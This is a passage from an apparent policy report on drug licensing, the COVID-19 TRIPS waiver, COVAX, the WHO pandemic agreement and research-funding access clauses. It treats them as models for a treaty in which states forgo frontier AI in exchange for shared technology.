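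A pool can also bring together patents from several companies. Apotex had to ask three companies for permission before exporting its HIV tablet to Rwanda. A manufacturer with sublicences from the Pool can combine different companies' drugs in one pill, an advantage that Gore stressed in Managing IP's *Medicines Patent Pool model increases access to medicine with solid business case*.

The Pool began with HIV and signed its first cancer licence in October 2022. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Nilotinib Licence* describes this agreement with Novartis for a leukaemia drug. The sublicences are non-exclusive and carry a royalty. The territory includes seven middle-income countries where Novartis had patents or pending applications: Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Tunisia. But the licence came fifteen years after the United States approved nilotinib in 2007.

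By 2025 the Medicines Patent Pool had agreements with more than twenty patent holders. The agreements covered 13 medicines for HIV, three for hepatitis C and a smaller number for tuberculosis, cancer, COVID-19 and other conditions. Generic firms had used them to supply nearly 150 countries. The Pool has worked with 93 manufacturers and developers in 24 countries since it began (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026).

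### Why companies take part

Licensing a drug for poor countries costs most companies little. Ken Shadlen, a political economist at the London School of Economics, told Devex that a company saves effort by negotiating once with the Pool instead of separately with each generic firm. It may also receive royalties, usually small ones, starting at about 3 per cent of sales. The Conversation's *Pharma’s expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered* adds that generic firms can take over some of the safety monitoring after a drug is approved. Companies also gain goodwill, and a voluntary licence makes a compulsory one less likely.

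The South African campaign group Health Justice Initiative, in *Gilead’s License & Implications for Access* (2024), calls voluntary licences "a ruse for market control". To get a licence, a generic firm may have to promise not to sell in every country that the patent holder wants to keep for itself, even where no patent prevents sales. The licence can still do a great deal of good in the countries it covers, as with lenacapavir.

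### Lenacapavir's trials and price

Lenacapavir prevents HIV infection with two injections a year. Its American maker, Gilead Sciences, compared it with daily pills in the PURPOSE 1 trial, which enrolled adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 participants who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who took an older pill and 39 of the 2,136 who took a newer one.

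The trial had no placebo group because effective pills already existed. Instead, the researchers tested people who applied to join and worked out how many of those with HIV had caught it recently (PrEPWatch, 2025). From this they estimated how fast the virus was spreading among people without protection. In a second trial, PURPOSE 2, which enrolled men and gender-diverse people, lenacapavir reduced infections by 96 per cent compared with such an estimate and by 89 per cent compared with a daily pill. Lenacapavir has an advantage over pills partly because many people given pills do not take them every day.

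Gilead charges $28,218 a year for lenacapavir as HIV prevention in the United States, according to the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) briefing *Gilead’s Voluntary License on Lenacapavir* (2025). The briefing cites research suggesting that generic firms could sell it at large scale for about $40 a year, roughly 1/700 of the American price, and still make a 30 per cent profit.

### What Gilead's licence says

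Gilead had licensed earlier HIV drugs through the Pool, but it licensed lenacapavir directly to six generic firms, four in India, one in Egypt and one in Pakistan. Gilead (2024) announced the agreements that October, more than eight months before the FDA approved the drug for prevention. AVAC (2024), an HIV prevention group, welcomed the early date because manufacturers could begin work while the trials were running.

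Gilead's *Lenacapavir License Agreement* (2024), which is public, allows the firms to make lenacapavir and sell it in 120 countries and territories, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Vietnam. They may sell it only to prevent HIV or to treat patients who have already taken many other HIV drugs. They may not combine it with any other active ingredient, which rules out the combination pills and injections that a patent pool makes possible.

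The firms pay no royalty, but they must let Gilead use any improvements they make, free of charge and anywhere in the world. In return, Gilead provides its manufacturing process, test methods, stability data, samples and information on impurities. The contract requires this package to be enough for commercial-scale production. A firm has 90 days after signing to ask for it, and Gilead must start delivering within 30 days of the request. This promise to transfer technology is much more precise than the one in Article 66.2 of TRIPS, although it does not include visiting engineers.

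Gilead also waives its American data exclusivity so that the firms can obtain "tentative approval" from the FDA, meaning that a generic meets American standards but cannot yet go on sale in the United States. Tentative approval is enough for many poorer countries and international buyers.

Each firm must meet the quality standards in the technology package and those of every country where it sells. Gilead may normally inspect a factory once a year to check compliance. If the firm fails to correct a defect within 90 days, Gilead may suspend the licence.

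The strictest terms concern sales outside the 120 countries, which the contract calls diversion. Every unit must carry a serial number, and the packaging must state which country or region it is for. The firms report monthly on what they made, what they sold and who bought it. If any product reaches another country, the firm owes Gilead its estimated lost revenue plus the cost of the investigation, even if the firm did nothing wrong. A year's supply for 100 people would bring in $4,000 at the generic price, but if it reached the United States, the firm could owe up to $2.8 million at list price, plus the cost of the investigation.

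Either side can end the contract if the other does not remedy a serious breach within 60 days. After a case of diversion, Gilead can end it with 30 days' notice and may also cancel its more recent licences with the same firm. It can terminate immediately if the firm changes owners. Otherwise the licence lasts in each country until the last relevant patent expires or for twelve years, whichever is longer, and the firm can then keep using the know-how. Governments are not parties to the contract, so a health ministry would have no right under it to contest a termination.

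### From approval to the first generic deliveries

Until the generic firms can meet demand, Gilead is selling its own version to poorer countries at no profit. In July 2025, Gilead agreed to supply enough for up to two million people over three years through the Global Fund, which finances HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes (Gilead, 2025). In April 2026, the United States and the Global Fund raised their joint target to three million people through 2028, according to The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026). By then, Gilead's product had reached nine African countries.

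The FDA approved the first generic, made by Dr. Reddy's of India, in October 2026, 16 months after it approved the original for prevention. Cullinan's *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (2026) gives the expected price as $40 a year. According to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026), the first shipment reached Zambia in November, another was due in Uganda within days, and a third was due in Zimbabwe in early 2027.

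The licence was only one reason for this speed. Unitaid, the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a South African research institute gave money and technical help to Dr. Reddy's, and large buyers were already waiting. Even so, only about 125,000 people in Africa had started on lenacapavir by early November, around 4 per cent of the target for 2028. Demand far exceeded what Gilead could supply, according to Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026).

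A shortage of tablets could slow the next stage. People starting lenacapavir take four tablets over the first two days, along with their first injections, to bring the drug to a protective level quickly. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026) reports that one licensed firm does not plan to make the tablets and that another was months from applying for approval. Each new patient needs the tablets only once, so the market is small. Gilead told campaigners that supplying generic versions was now up to the firms it had licensed. A treaty that promised only permission to manufacture could run into the same problem, because it would not require any firm to make an unprofitable part of the treatment.

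### Objections to the licence

MSF lists 26 middle-income countries and territories that the licence leaves out, including Brazil, China, Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico and Türkiye. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru hosted part of the PURPOSE 2 trial, and MSF argues that it is unethical to deny a drug to communities that helped test it. The International AIDS Society (2024) praised the licences but warned that they left out millions of people. In Health GAP's *Gilead’s Access Strategy for Lenacapavir Will Unnecessarily Prolong the HIV Pandemic* (2024), activists called for affordable supply to every low- and middle-income country.

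MSF found granted or pending patents in at least 16 of the 26, but none in force in the other ten. The six licensed firms know how to make the drug but apparently can't supply even those ten, because they have agreed not to sell outside the territory. Some of the Pool's licences, and some of Gilead's earlier ones, allow sales wherever patents don't block them.

UNAIDS (2024), the United Nations programme on HIV, welcomed the licence's coverage of HIV treatment but asked Gilead to stop restricting it to "heavily treatment-experienced patients". Lenacapavir might later help many others with HIV. MSF adds that the tracking rules could expose patients' identities and make it harder to treat people who move across borders.

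Gilead (2025) describes the 120 countries as "high-incidence, resource-limited" places that account for a large share of the world's HIV burden. It argues that six competing firms will supply enough of the drug and lower its cost. The contract's stated reason for limiting resale is to keep the drug affordable for local patients and protect them from counterfeits.

These are sensible reasons for including Zambia, but they do not fully explain the list. It includes the Bahamas and Barbados, which the World Bank classes as high-income, but omits Brazil, a middle-income country where about a million people have HIV. The most likely explanation is market size, since Gilead would lose very little by giving up sales in the Bahamas, while Brazil's public health system could be one of its largest customers.

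Collucci's *Brasil assina dois acordos com farmacêuticas* (2026) reports that Brazil's talks over lenacapavir had failed by July 2026, when it signed agreements with two other companies on new ways to prevent HIV. In September, Gilead and the Pan American Health Organization announced that Latin American countries outside the licence could buy Gilead's own product through the organization's purchasing funds. Make Medicines Affordable objected in *A pathway is not access* (2026) that the announcement gave no price, quantities or delivery dates. The arrangement may get the drug to patients in these countries, but it does not let their manufacturers make it.

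### The territory of a licence under an AI agreement

A frontier state that let companies choose the countries would have little to offer the states it most needed to persuade. Zambia and Malawi are on Gilead's list, but neither could build frontier AI any time soon. They also got the licence without promising anything in return, and an AI treaty gives them nothing extra if it offers a licence that companies would grant anyway.

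Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico and Türkiye are not on the list. None of them is at the frontier of AI, but each has engineers, universities and an economy large enough to pay for substantial computing power, and Malaysia already hosts one of Asia's largest clusters of data centres. Wealth makes a country both a better market for drugs and better able to develop AI, so voluntary licences tend to exclude the middle-income states whose promises to forgo frontier AI would matter most.

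India is an important exception, because it is on Gilead's list and is probably better placed to build advanced AI than any of those four. But it has many people with HIV, and its factories are essential to supplying the rest of the territory. Most of Gilead's Indian patent applications were still pending when it signed the licence. India might have rejected them, so Gilead had good reason to bring Indian firms under contract.

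A frontier state would probably have to pay the patent holder to include a country like Brazil. Suppose a middle-income state has 100,000 people who need the kidney tablet but can afford to treat only 20,000 of them at $3,000 a year, for a total of $60 million. With a generic at $150, it could treat everyone for $15 million. If the original company's tablets also cost $150 to make, the company would lose $57 million in annual profit and get back only $750,000 from a 5 per cent royalty. The frontier state would have to pay the company about $56 million a year to cover the loss on one drug in one country. Ten such drugs would cost it more than half a billion dollars a year.

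That may be a reasonable price for a promise not to build frontier AI, especially since 80,000 more people would receive treatment. But the company might ask for more than its lost profit, because other governments could cite the new low price in their own negotiations.

The Pool could run such a scheme, with the frontier state paying the company and the Pool choosing and monitoring the manufacturers. It has occasionally extended licences to richer countries. In 2020, it agreed a dolutegravir licence with ViiV for Malaysia and three other upper-middle-income countries. But the Pool exists to improve public health, and it might refuse to withhold a medicine from patients over their government's AI policy.

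Gilead's contract also suggests how a frontier state could respond if a forgoing state broke its promise. Gilead can order a firm to stop selling in an entire country if it reasonably believes that large quantities are being diverted abroad. Patients already taking the drug may continue if they have no adequate alternative. An AI agreement could suspend licences on similar terms, but new patients would then be unable to get the medicine because of their government's decision. A forgoing state should therefore insist that an independent body decide whether it has broken the agreement, rather than the frontier state or the patent holder.

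## The COVID-19 vaccine waiver

Voluntary licences let the patent holder decide which countries get a medicine. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the WTO to remove that choice for the length of the COVID-19 pandemic by suspending much of TRIPS. The WTO took twenty months to adopt a far narrower decision, and by then the vaccine shortage was mostly over. The governments that promised vaccines to poorer countries also wanted the same doses for their own citizens, a problem that had hardly arisen with HIV drugs.

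### What India and South Africa asked for

The request, published as the WTO's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, which includes trade secrets and trial data. It applied to anything that helped to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, including vaccines, tests, medicines and ventilators. Under the proposed waiver, a country could have let its firms copy any of these without a licence, and no other WTO member could have complained that this broke TRIPS.

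The waiver would not have required any company to teach its methods. A government could have ordered companies in its own territory to disclose them, but the makers of the most sought-after vaccines were in the United States and Europe.

When the TRIPS Council debated the proposal on 16 October, nearly all its supporters were developing or least-developed countries, according to KEI's *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)* (2020). The United States, the European Union, Britain, Switzerland and Japan opposed it. They argued that patents were not holding up supply, that governments could already issue compulsory licences, and that companies would invest less in responding to the next pandemic if they lost their rights in this one. Supporters replied that compulsory licences apply to only one country and one product at a time and do not cover trade secrets. By September 2021 the sponsors included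 the African Group and the group of least-developed countries, according to the WTO's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2021).

On 5 May 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would support a waiver for vaccines. Lacenere points out in *WTO Authorizes Partial TRIPS Waiver For Covid-19 Vaccines* that the administration did not mention tests, medicines or ventilators. The announcement broke the rich countries' united opposition and made it harder for the others to refuse to negotiate. The European Union still rejected a waiver and proposed clearer rules on compulsory licensing instead. The final text followed the European approach but covered only vaccines, in line with the American position.

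### What the WTO allowed

WTO members adopted the *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) on 17 June 2022. Until June 2027, it lets any developing country authorize a firm to make COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export any share of them to other developing countries. It waives the Article 31 rule that most of the output must be for the domestic market. The government need not seek a voluntary licence first, can act by emergency decree, and can consider a programme's humanitarian purpose when it sets the payment to the patent owner. The decision also confirms that the TRIPS article on trial data does not prevent quick approval of these vaccines.

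Most of what the WTO's June 2022 decision allowed was already legal. SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022* (2022), from a research project at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, found that only the export rule had changed in substance. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) called the outcome "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver". The decision also encouraged developing countries that already made COVID-19 vaccines, which had the most suitable factories, to promise not to use it, and China did so.

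No country appears to have used the decision. Members had given themselves six months to decide whether to extend it to tests and treatments. They missed that deadline in December 2022, while the United States asked its trade commission to study the market. In February 2024 they reported that they could not agree. Drug companies had argued that an extension was unnecessary because Merck and Pfizer had licensed their COVID-19 pills through the Medicines Patent Pool. But Pfizer's licence left out Brazil, as Gilead's did three years later.

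The negotiations were slow compared with the production of vaccines:

| Date | The waiver | Vaccine supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | India and South Africa make their proposal | Rich countries have already ordered large quantities of vaccines that are still in trials |
| December 2020 | WTO members remain divided | Britain and the United States begin mass vaccination |
| February and March 2021 | The deadlock continues | COVAX, the international vaccine-buying scheme, makes its first delivery, to Ghana; India then restricts exports |
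| May 2021 | The United States backs a waiver for vaccines | More than half of American adults have had at least one dose |
| November 2021 | The WTO postpones its ministerial conference because of the Omicron variant | India resumes exports to COVAX |
| June 2022 | The WTO adopts its decision | Supply exceeds demand, and a South African factory licensed to produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine has no orders |

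Even if the waiver had been approved as soon as it was proposed in October 2020, it would probably not have relieved the worst of the shortage. Devex's *Without shared tech, South Africa's mRNA COVID-19 jab faces 2-year lag* estimated that a new manufacturer would need 12 to 18 months to produce an mRNA vaccine with an existing producer's help. A firm that started that October would have produced its first doses in late 2021 at the earliest. A waiver might have done more for tests and pills, which are easier to copy, but the final decision excluded them.

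### Why poorer countries went without

In early 2021 there were too few doses for everyone. By the end of the year, manufacturers had produced about 11 billion, roughly two for every adult in the world. Yet in February 2022 only 11 per cent of Africa's population was fully vaccinated, and only 10 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, according to Common Dreams (2022). Patents and missing know-how may explain the early shortage, but they can't explain why so many doses went to people in richer countries.

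Advance purchases explain much of that. In 2020, rich countries signed contracts for several vaccines each, and Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. This was reasonable at first, since nobody knew which vaccines would work, and the money helped companies build capacity before the trials ended. But after several vaccines worked, these countries kept their priority for deliveries and later used some of the surplus for booster shots while health workers elsewhere were waiting for a first dose.

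Export limits made the shortage worse. The European Union required companies to get permission for vaccine exports, and in March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment to Australia. The United States gave its own manufacturers priority for scarce supplies such as filters and the bags used to grow cells. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Biden to lift these restrictions. A country with a patent licence and a trained workforce could still have lacked materials, since Pfizer's vaccine required 280 components from 19 countries.

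The Serum Institute also shows how much a licence can achieve when the original maker helps. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the company in June 2020 and shared the production process, and within a year the Serum Institute was making tens of millions of doses a month. It already had factories and experienced staff, and the vaccine was simpler to make than Moderna's or Pfizer's. The licence let the Serum Institute supply dozens of poorer countries, but when infections surged in India, the government kept the doses at home, and the licence gave those countries no way to get them out.

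Patents still mattered, because together with trade secrets they let each company decide who else could make its vaccine. AstraZeneca licensed manufacturers in several countries, while Moderna and Pfizer relied mainly on their own plants and on contractors. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked Moderna about sharing its technology, the company replied that it knew of no idle mRNA capacity and that transfers took a lot of time from a small number of experienced staff. That was a serious constraint in 2021, when the same staff were expanding Moderna's own production, but it's a weaker reason for refusing to help in later years.

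### Moderna's patent pledge and the Afrigen hub

Moderna's patent pledge was a partial test of what a waiver could have achieved. On 8 October 2020, six days after India and South Africa proposed the waiver, Moderna (2020) promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". The same day, MSF's American branch, Doctors Without Borders (2020), objected that the pledge left out know-how and technology. No independent manufacturer brought a copy of Moderna's vaccine to market.

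The most serious attempt began in June 2021, when the World Health Organization (WHO) chose Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach other manufacturers to make it. WHO asked Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech for help, but they did not respond, according to Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa Made Moderna's Vaccine?*. Afrigen's scientists therefore worked from published sources. They copied Moderna's vaccine instead of Pfizer's because of the pledge.

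Afrigen had made its first tiny batches by early February 2022 (Meyer, 2022, *Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology*), but regulators require much more than a laboratory batch before they approve a vaccine. Afrigen developed its own manufacturing process and 14 methods for testing the product, and tried the vaccine in mice, rats, hamsters and monkeys. It did not obtain certification for good manufacturing practice, the quality standard for medicines, until May 2026. By then it had dropped plans for human trials of the COVID-19 vaccine, according to the Medicines Patent Pool, which runs the programme with WHO.

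Afrigen told Human Rights Watch that with a technology transfer it could have had a vaccine ready for trials months earlier. According to the case study *Our project, your problem?*, it also faced precarious funding and the threat of patent litigation. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell sharply after 2022, and Moderna itself paused plans in 2024 for a factory in Kenya that would have made up to 500 million doses a year, citing low demand.

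The programme now aims to build lasting mRNA production in poorer countries, with research on vaccines for tuberculosis, HIV and influenza. It has 14 manufacturing partners outside South Africa, including firms in Brazil, Bangladesh, Senegal and Vietnam. The first transfer, to the South African vaccine producer Biovac, finished in September 2024, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. In *From vision to reality*, the Medicines Patent Pool expected every partner to have demonstrated the technology by December 2026. By October 2026 only four demonstrations were complete, with three more due by the end of the year.

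The mRNA programme is also short of money. At a launch event in October 2025, its leaders set a goal of up to 1.9 billion doses in a future pandemic (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). A year later they were seeking €25 million for coordination over four years, and separate funding to develop each vaccine. The Medicines Patent Pool warns that factories may be underused if they have no products to sell. A state that gave up frontier AI and received the know-how for a pandemic vaccine would face the same problem, so it would do better to ask for a routine vaccine that its factory could make between pandemics. It would also need to secure low prices itself. In Health Policy Watch's *WHO’s mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces ‘Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses’*, critics complained that the programme's conditions on affordability were weak.

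Moderna's pledge is an imperfect test of a waiver. Nobody knew when Moderna would consider the pandemic over, and other companies claimed patents on the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. *The Future of Epidemic and Pandemic Vaccines* argues that it was risky to build a factory based on a voluntary promise that might not be enforceable. A waiver with a fixed term of several years would have given investors more confidence, but they would still have lacked Moderna's manufacturing process.

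The warning about voluntary promises proved correct. In March 2022 Moderna replaced the pledge with a permanent one that covered only vaccines for use in 92 low- and middle-income countries, saying that supply was "no longer a barrier to access" elsewhere (Moderna, 2022). The 92 did not include South Africa, Brazil, Argentina or Serbia, all of which have firms in the mRNA programme. The new pledge still protected Afrigen if it exported the vaccine to Kenya, but not if it sold the vaccine in South Africa.

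Moderna then sued Pfizer and BioNTech, claiming that their vaccine used its inventions. Pfizer and BioNTech argued in the English High Court that the original pledge protected them until May 2023. The court ruled in 2024 that the pledge was "at most a temporary forbearance" and that Moderna had in any case withdrawn it by 7 March 2022, according to The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*. Moderna won again on appeal in August 2025, which could allow it to seek damages, according to JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*. A state that forgoes frontier AI should therefore insist on a signed licence with a fixed term, because a company can narrow a public pledge after others have relied on it.

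### COVAX

COVAX was meant to prevent rich countries from taking most of the vaccine. Gavi, an international vaccine-funding alliance, ran it with WHO and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. Countries would buy doses together, with richer members paying for their own and donors paying for those of the 92 poorer economies. Each participating country would receive enough for a fifth of its population before any received more.

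COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies. Gavi estimates that these doses helped prevent 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies, but delivery took about three times as long as planned.

Rich countries weakened COVAX from the start by supporting it while making their own deals with manufacturers. They had cash in 2020, but COVAX was still raising money and so signed many of its contracts later. In May 2021, Moderna agreed to supply COVAX with up to 500 million doses, but scheduled only 34 million for that year. COVAX had also relied on the Serum Institute of India for much of its early supply, and lost that supply for eight months when India restricted exports.

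Donations filled part of the gap. Rich countries gave away doses they had ordered and no longer needed, but these often arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date, so health ministries couldn't plan vaccination campaigns around them. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because they could not distribute them in time.

COVAX could not force a government to release doses. India's restrictions were understandable when its hospitals were running out of oxygen, and a government that kept exporting might have lost the next election. A state's promise to supply a product is therefore least reliable when the product is scarce and the state's own citizens are dying for lack of it. The kidney tablet would pose a much smaller problem than an AI-designed vaccine against a new virus, because kidney disease progresses slowly and factories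 could expand within a year or two to supply both countries.

A licence can help in that case only if the forgoing state prepares before the emergency. It would need a working factory at home, staff who had already made a similar vaccine, and a stock of imported materials. A small country could share a factory with its neighbours, but would then depend on their willingness to export. The timetable for mRNA vaccines suggests that the first doses would probably arrive too late if the frontier state transferred the technology only after an outbreak began.

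### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is meant to secure a share of vaccines in advance. Under its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop vaccines, tests and medicines. In return, manufacturers would share the products. As in the proposed AI bargain, one side cooperates on a shared danger and receives some of the resulting inventions.

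Under Article 12 (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic, the manufacturer would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of its production as it was made. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest of the share at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

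Taking a share of doses as they are produced addresses the main weakness of COVAX, which had to wait its turn. Suppose a frontier state has 300 million people who need two doses each, and its factories make 100 million doses a month. If it supplies its own people first, other countries get nothing for six months. If it sets aside 20 per cent from the first day, other countries get 120 million doses in those six months, and the last of its own citizens wait seven and a half months instead of six. Its government might find even that six-week delay hard to defend while people were dying at home.

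The agreement is much weaker on manufacturing rights. The contracts must include "options" for licences to firms in developing countries, but the article doesn't require a company to grant one. Governments must promote or encourage technology transfer, but only "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse. This is also the main fault of Article 66.2 of TRIPS. The agreement also requires governments to adopt policies on access conditions in research funding (WHO, 2025), which the next section covers.

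The exchange is not yet in force because countries have still not agreed on the annex that will set out its details. The agreement will open for signature only after they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year. They held their ninth round in November and reported considerable progress but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow from January to March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal for finalizing the annex.

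Countries disagree most about when a company must accept binding obligations. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African Group's model, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and users would accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's model would build on existing laboratories and databases and set different conditions for different users. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts. The European Union and other industrialized countries replied that imposing full obligations at the start of research would slow it, burden small companies and encourage scientists to get their data elsewhere.

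The European Union's chief negotiator has criticized the developing countries' "transactional approach". Indonesia replied in September 2026 that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia's position is reasonable after COVAX. But the European criticism also has some merit, because companies may not need the official system. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had published online, without a sample of the virus. Pakistan has argued that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for prompt, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That may persuade a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, though in an emergency it would probably use whatever sequence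 it could find.

A country that shares a sequence also can't take it back if the vaccines never come. States that forgo frontier AI would be in a stronger position, at least those able to build it, because they have to keep their promise every year and could stop if the other side broke its own. They would still benefit from settling the terms before signing. Delay is a particular problem for small countries, because the longer the talks last, the more likely their few negotiators are to move on. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that some African governments could send only one or two negotiators to the original talks, while others sent 20 to 25.

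The United States, home to Moderna and Pfizer, took no part in the final negotiations after President Trump announced its withdrawal from WHO, and the agreement will not bind it, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. WHO could still sign contracts with American manufacturers, but the agreement would not stop the US government from blocking their exports.

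## Access conditions in research funding contracts

COVID-19 vaccine makers had little reason to share their technology once every government wanted the vaccines. A research funder can ask for access earlier, while the company still needs money and nobody knows whether the product will work. Funders usually do this through a global access clause, which requires the recipient to make the resulting product available and affordable in poorer countries.

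### What an early promise costs

In the earlier example, supplying the kidney tablet cheaply to one middle-income country cost the company about $56 million a year, or $560 million over ten years. When a project begins, the chance of an approved drug is perhaps 1 in 50, and any sales are more than ten years away. If a government asks the company to promise the same cheap supply at that point, the expected loss is about $11 million. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, that is less than $3 million today.

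A government can save money by negotiating access before the research starts, when it has more bargaining power. Several research teams may want the same grant, and the funder can choose one that accepts the access condition. If the government would have funded the research anyway, it may get the condition at no extra cost. After a successful trial, one company controls the drug and can demand far more than it would lose by granting access. The low price of an early condition is not itself a saving, because each project has only a 1-in-50 chance of producing a drug. To expect ten drugs, the government would need conditions in 500 projects.

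### Two contracts compared

CEPI and the Gates Foundation have used access clauses more than most funders. The *Equitable Access Framework* (2023) builds access obligations into CEPI's investments. The foundation's standard grant terms include a global access commitment, and according to its *Global Access Statement*, it may also require a separate agreement.

Two contracts from early 2020 are public, with many figures blacked out. CEPI and Novavax's *Outbreak Response Funding Agreement (Step 2)* (2020) funded a small American company to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. The Gates Foundation and Immunocore's *Amended & Restated Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2020) accompanied an investment of up to $40 million in a British company working on treatments for HIV and tuberculosis. Both companies kept ownership of their inventions.

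| Term | CEPI and Novavax | Gates Foundation and Immunocore |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Reasonable enough to give populations in need access | Affordable to the people most in need, with a limit on what the company may recover |
| Volume | Up to a set share of pandemic production, offered to a global buyer | "Diligent efforts" to make the product available, with no set share |
| Territory | The countries that the global buyer supplies | A list of developing countries, which both sides must agree to change |
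| Events that let the funder bring in another maker | Novavax refuses or cannot do further work, seriously breaches the contract or becomes insolvent | Immunocore leaves a serious breach uncorrected, will not or cannot continue although funding is available, or becomes insolvent |

Words such as "affordable" are open to dispute. The Novavax contract calls for a price "reasonable to achieve Equitable Access for populations in need", as quoted in Think Global Health's *Global COVID-19 Contract Conundrum*. Other CEPI contracts used formulas, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 28 CEPI agreements. Some allowed a price equal to the cost of production plus a percentage. If the kidney tablet cost $120 a year to make and the markup were 25 per cent, buyers would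 pay $150, but somebody would have to check the company's accounts. The German company CureVac instead promised CEPI the lowest price it charged any similar buyer. That is easier to check, but it doesn't help if every similar buyer pays too much.

CEPI calls its right to bring in another manufacturer a public health licence. Novavax had to name back-up manufacturers before its Phase II trial. If CEPI used the licence, Novavax would have to give the new manufacturer its results, materials and technical help, at CEPI's expense, and could not sue. But CEPI could use the licence only after at least one regulator had approved the vaccine.

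The Gates Foundation's licence does not require it to wait for approval, although Immunocore can stop anyone from giving people a molecule that has not completed Phase I if Immunocore judges the risk unacceptable. The licence also allows factories in rich countries to produce for poorer ones. It covers the molecules Immunocore has already developed, but not the use of its technology to design more.

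Immunocore's contract also covers ways the promise could fail. Anyone who buys the company must take on its access commitments. If Immunocore tries to cancel the licence and the foundation challenges this in court, Immunocore cannot seek an order to stop production while the case continues. If Immunocore breaks its commitments, the foundation can also demand that it buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer for them.

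### CEPI's weaker policy of 2018

Legal experts at WHO, MSF and the Wellcome Trust helped write CEPI's first access policy, which contained specific commitments on prices and intellectual property. In December 2018 CEPI's board replaced them with a short statement of principles. MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak" and blamed pressure from industry. MSF also complained that the board had never made sure CEPI's contracts followed the original policy.

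CEPI replied that the old requirements had "proved to be a barrier to many potential partners" and argued that it could secure access better by negotiating separate terms with each company (Fletcher, 2019, *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines*). A year later MSF was "cautiously optimistic" because a board committee had begun reviewing every funding agreement. CEPI signed the detailed Novavax contract under the weaker policy, so a vague policy can still lead to a detailed contract. But a vague policy also lets a company in a strong bargaining position negotiate weaker terms, and outsiders cannot easily find out when this has happened.

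Some evidence supports CEPI's claim about partners. Halabi and colleagues found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and small biotechnology companies. They cite analyses suggesting that Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi preferred deals with rich governments, which offered better returns and attached fewer conditions. CEPI acknowledges that its terms depend on the "relative leverage of the negotiating parties".

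Halabi and colleagues interviewed CEPI's staff but not the companies, so they could not establish which condition, if any, led a company to decline CEPI's funding. Large companies might have preferred the governments' money even if CEPI had attached no conditions. Conditions also matter less to a company when the product has few paying customers. *Finding equipoise* (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, 2020), CEPI staff's own account of the policy change, describes CEPI's mission as developing vaccines where market incentives fail. A company gives up little by promising a low price for such a vaccine, but it also has little reason to make one unless the funder covers most of the cost.

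### Moderna, Oxford and Novavax

CEPI gave Moderna nearly $1 million in January 2020 under a first-stage agreement, which it used to start work quickly. These agreements set only broad expectations about access, and CEPI left the detailed terms for a larger second payment. Moderna did not need that payment because the US government committed up to $955 million to developing its vaccine. Public Citizen later concluded that Moderna appeared to be violating CEPI's principle that access should depend on public health need, not ability to pay.

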